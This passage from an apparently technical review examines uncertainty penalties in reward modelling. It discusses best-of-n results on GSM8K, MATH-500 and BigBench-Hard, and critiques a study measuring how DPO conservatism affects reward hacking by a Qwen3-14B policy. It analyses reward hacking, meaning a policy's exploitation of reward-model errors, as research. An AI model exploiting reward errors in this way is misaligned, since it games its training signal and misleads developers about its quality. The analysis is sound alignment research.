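They tested it on new GSM8K questions, on MATH-500, which has harder problems, and on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks outside mathematics. The predictor was not trained on the last two. The table shows the best accuracy at any $n$, followed by the accuracy at $n = 512$.

| How the response was chosen | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
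| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty greatly reduced the losses at large $n$. On GSM8K the result wasn't very sensitive to the penalty's strength. Accuracy at $n = 512$ was 76.0% at a strength of 0.4, 80.2% at 0.6 and 81.0% at 0.8 (0 means the reward model alone and 1 means the penalty alone). The predictor's training target mattered more. When the predictor had to reproduce the outputs of a random network, the usual choice in exploration research, accuracy at $n = 512$ was at most 74.9%, whatever the strength of the penalty. A predictor that imitated the reward model too well was also less useful, because its errors were small even on unusual responses.

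The last row of the table casts doubt on the idea that caution repairs the reward. Ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical response worked best on the two harder tests and lost less than a point on GSM8K. The reward model, a small one from the OpenAssistant project, added little here.

Much of the gain may also come from formatting. Responses were supposed to give the final number after a particular marker. In one example, the response the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and lacked the marker, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. In another, a short, correct answer with the marker rose from 976th place to first. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that on easier problems the penalty filters out badly formatted answers. Checking for the marker might have achieved part of the improvement. The study is therefore good evidence that a penalty can stop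 best-of-$n$ from picking strange responses, at least for one small language model, but weaker evidence that it helps a reward model rank responses by quality.

### Pessimism's Paradox

Sahoo and colleagues argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that caution at one stage of training can make a later stage worse. They trained three versions of Qwen3-14B on UltraFeedback using DPO, each with a different value of the coefficient $\tau$. A larger $\tau$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point. They then trained each version online on GSM8K questions, using the average score of three 1.7B-parameter reward models as the reward, and measured true accuracy throughout.

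The more conservative versions gave responses closer to the reward models' training data. Between the lowest and highest $\tau$, the average cosine distance fell from about 0.175 to 0.163. But the reward models disagreed more about these responses, and the measured reward hacking (the policy's exploitation of reward errors) increased:

| DPO coefficient $\tau$ | Average disagreement | Reward hacking |
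|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 1.80 | 31.1 |
| 1.000 | 2.03 | 43.0 |
| 2.379 | 2.09 | 145.8 |

Sahoo and colleagues measured hacking by dividing the learned reward and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracting the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and summing the positive differences over training.

This is thin evidence for a general rule. Three values would fall in this order by chance one time in six, and the paper reports no repeated runs. The online stage also penalised moving away from its starting policy, and this penalty grew with $\tau$, so the three versions differed in both stages. The gap was negative for most of the training, so the learned reward was doing worse than accuracy, each relative to its starting value, which is the opposite of hacking. In the least conservative run, the gap fell as low as −3 million. Dividing by a starting reward close to zero can produce such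 values, and it makes the totals hard to compare.

The proposed mechanism also has problems. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high $\tau$ makes the policy's responses less varied and therefore easier to push into the reward models' blind spots. But entropy, which measures this variety, was nearly the same for all three policies (0.81 to 0.82), and their proof implies that it should rise with $\tau$, not fall. They acknowledge that they tested only three values of $\tau$ and one family of models.

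The study also doesn't test a lower confidence bound. Its conservative method keeps the model close to a reference model, and its online training rewarded the average score with no penalty for disagreement. If the pattern holds up, it would be a reason to penalise uncertainty about the reward instead of distance from the reference model. A cautious first stage may not make further online training safe.

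### Good behaviour that nobody sampled

A penalty on uncertainty lowers the scores of unfamiliar responses whether they are good or bad. In the length and correctness example, a short, correct answer has features (−1, 1), so its uncertainty is 14.1, the same as for the long, wrong one. Even if the reward model had the right weights and gave the short answer 2 points, the penalty would lower its score to −0.8. The policy would then avoid an answer that people would prefer to an ordinary one 88% of the time.

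The theory behind caution does not account for this drawback. Yu and colleagues prove that their method beats ordinary best-of-$n$ in a simplified setting, where the true reward depends only on features that vary among typical responses. Anything unusual about a response is then irrelevant to its quality, so avoiding unusual responses does no harm. That assumption may nearly hold for school mathematics with a fixed answer format, but it fails for a grieving user who would have liked an answer drawing on their faith, when the models almost always give secular ones.

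Over several rounds of training, the penalty can also preserve the gap in the data. If the policy avoids religious answers because labellers have never compared them, the next batch of on-policy comparisons won't contain any either, and the uncertainty about them will stay high.

A developer can avoid this by subtracting uncertainty from the score when choosing which responses to give users, and adding it when choosing which to send to labellers, as DeltaUCB does. Zhu and colleagues similarly suggest collecting comparisons between pairs whose feature differences are poorly covered so far. A developer who can't afford labels now could record the high-scoring responses that the penalty rejected, and have people judge those first when money becomes available.

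Whether penalising unfamiliar responses is worthwhile depends on how bad the bad ones are. Suppose 90% of a policy's possible unfamiliar responses are half a point better than its usual ones, and 10% are 6 points worse. Suppressing them all gives up 0.45 points on average and avoids a loss of 0.6, so the penalty helps. If the bad ones are only 2 points worse, the penalty avoids a loss of just 0.2 and does more harm than good. Advice on drug doses probably resembles the first case, and short stories the second. These sums slightly understate the penalty's benefit, because training favours whichever responses the reward model overrates, so bad responses would make up more than 10% of the unfamiliar responses the policy actually gave.

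Pessimism also requires a familiar alternative that is good enough to fall back on. Dai and colleagues point out that the reward model may be unable to judge any response to an unfamiliar prompt reliably. If a developer has removed every request about weapons from the preference data, the data cover neither refusals nor dangerous instructions well. A penalty that favours typical responses might even favour the instructions, because most responses in the data are meant to help.
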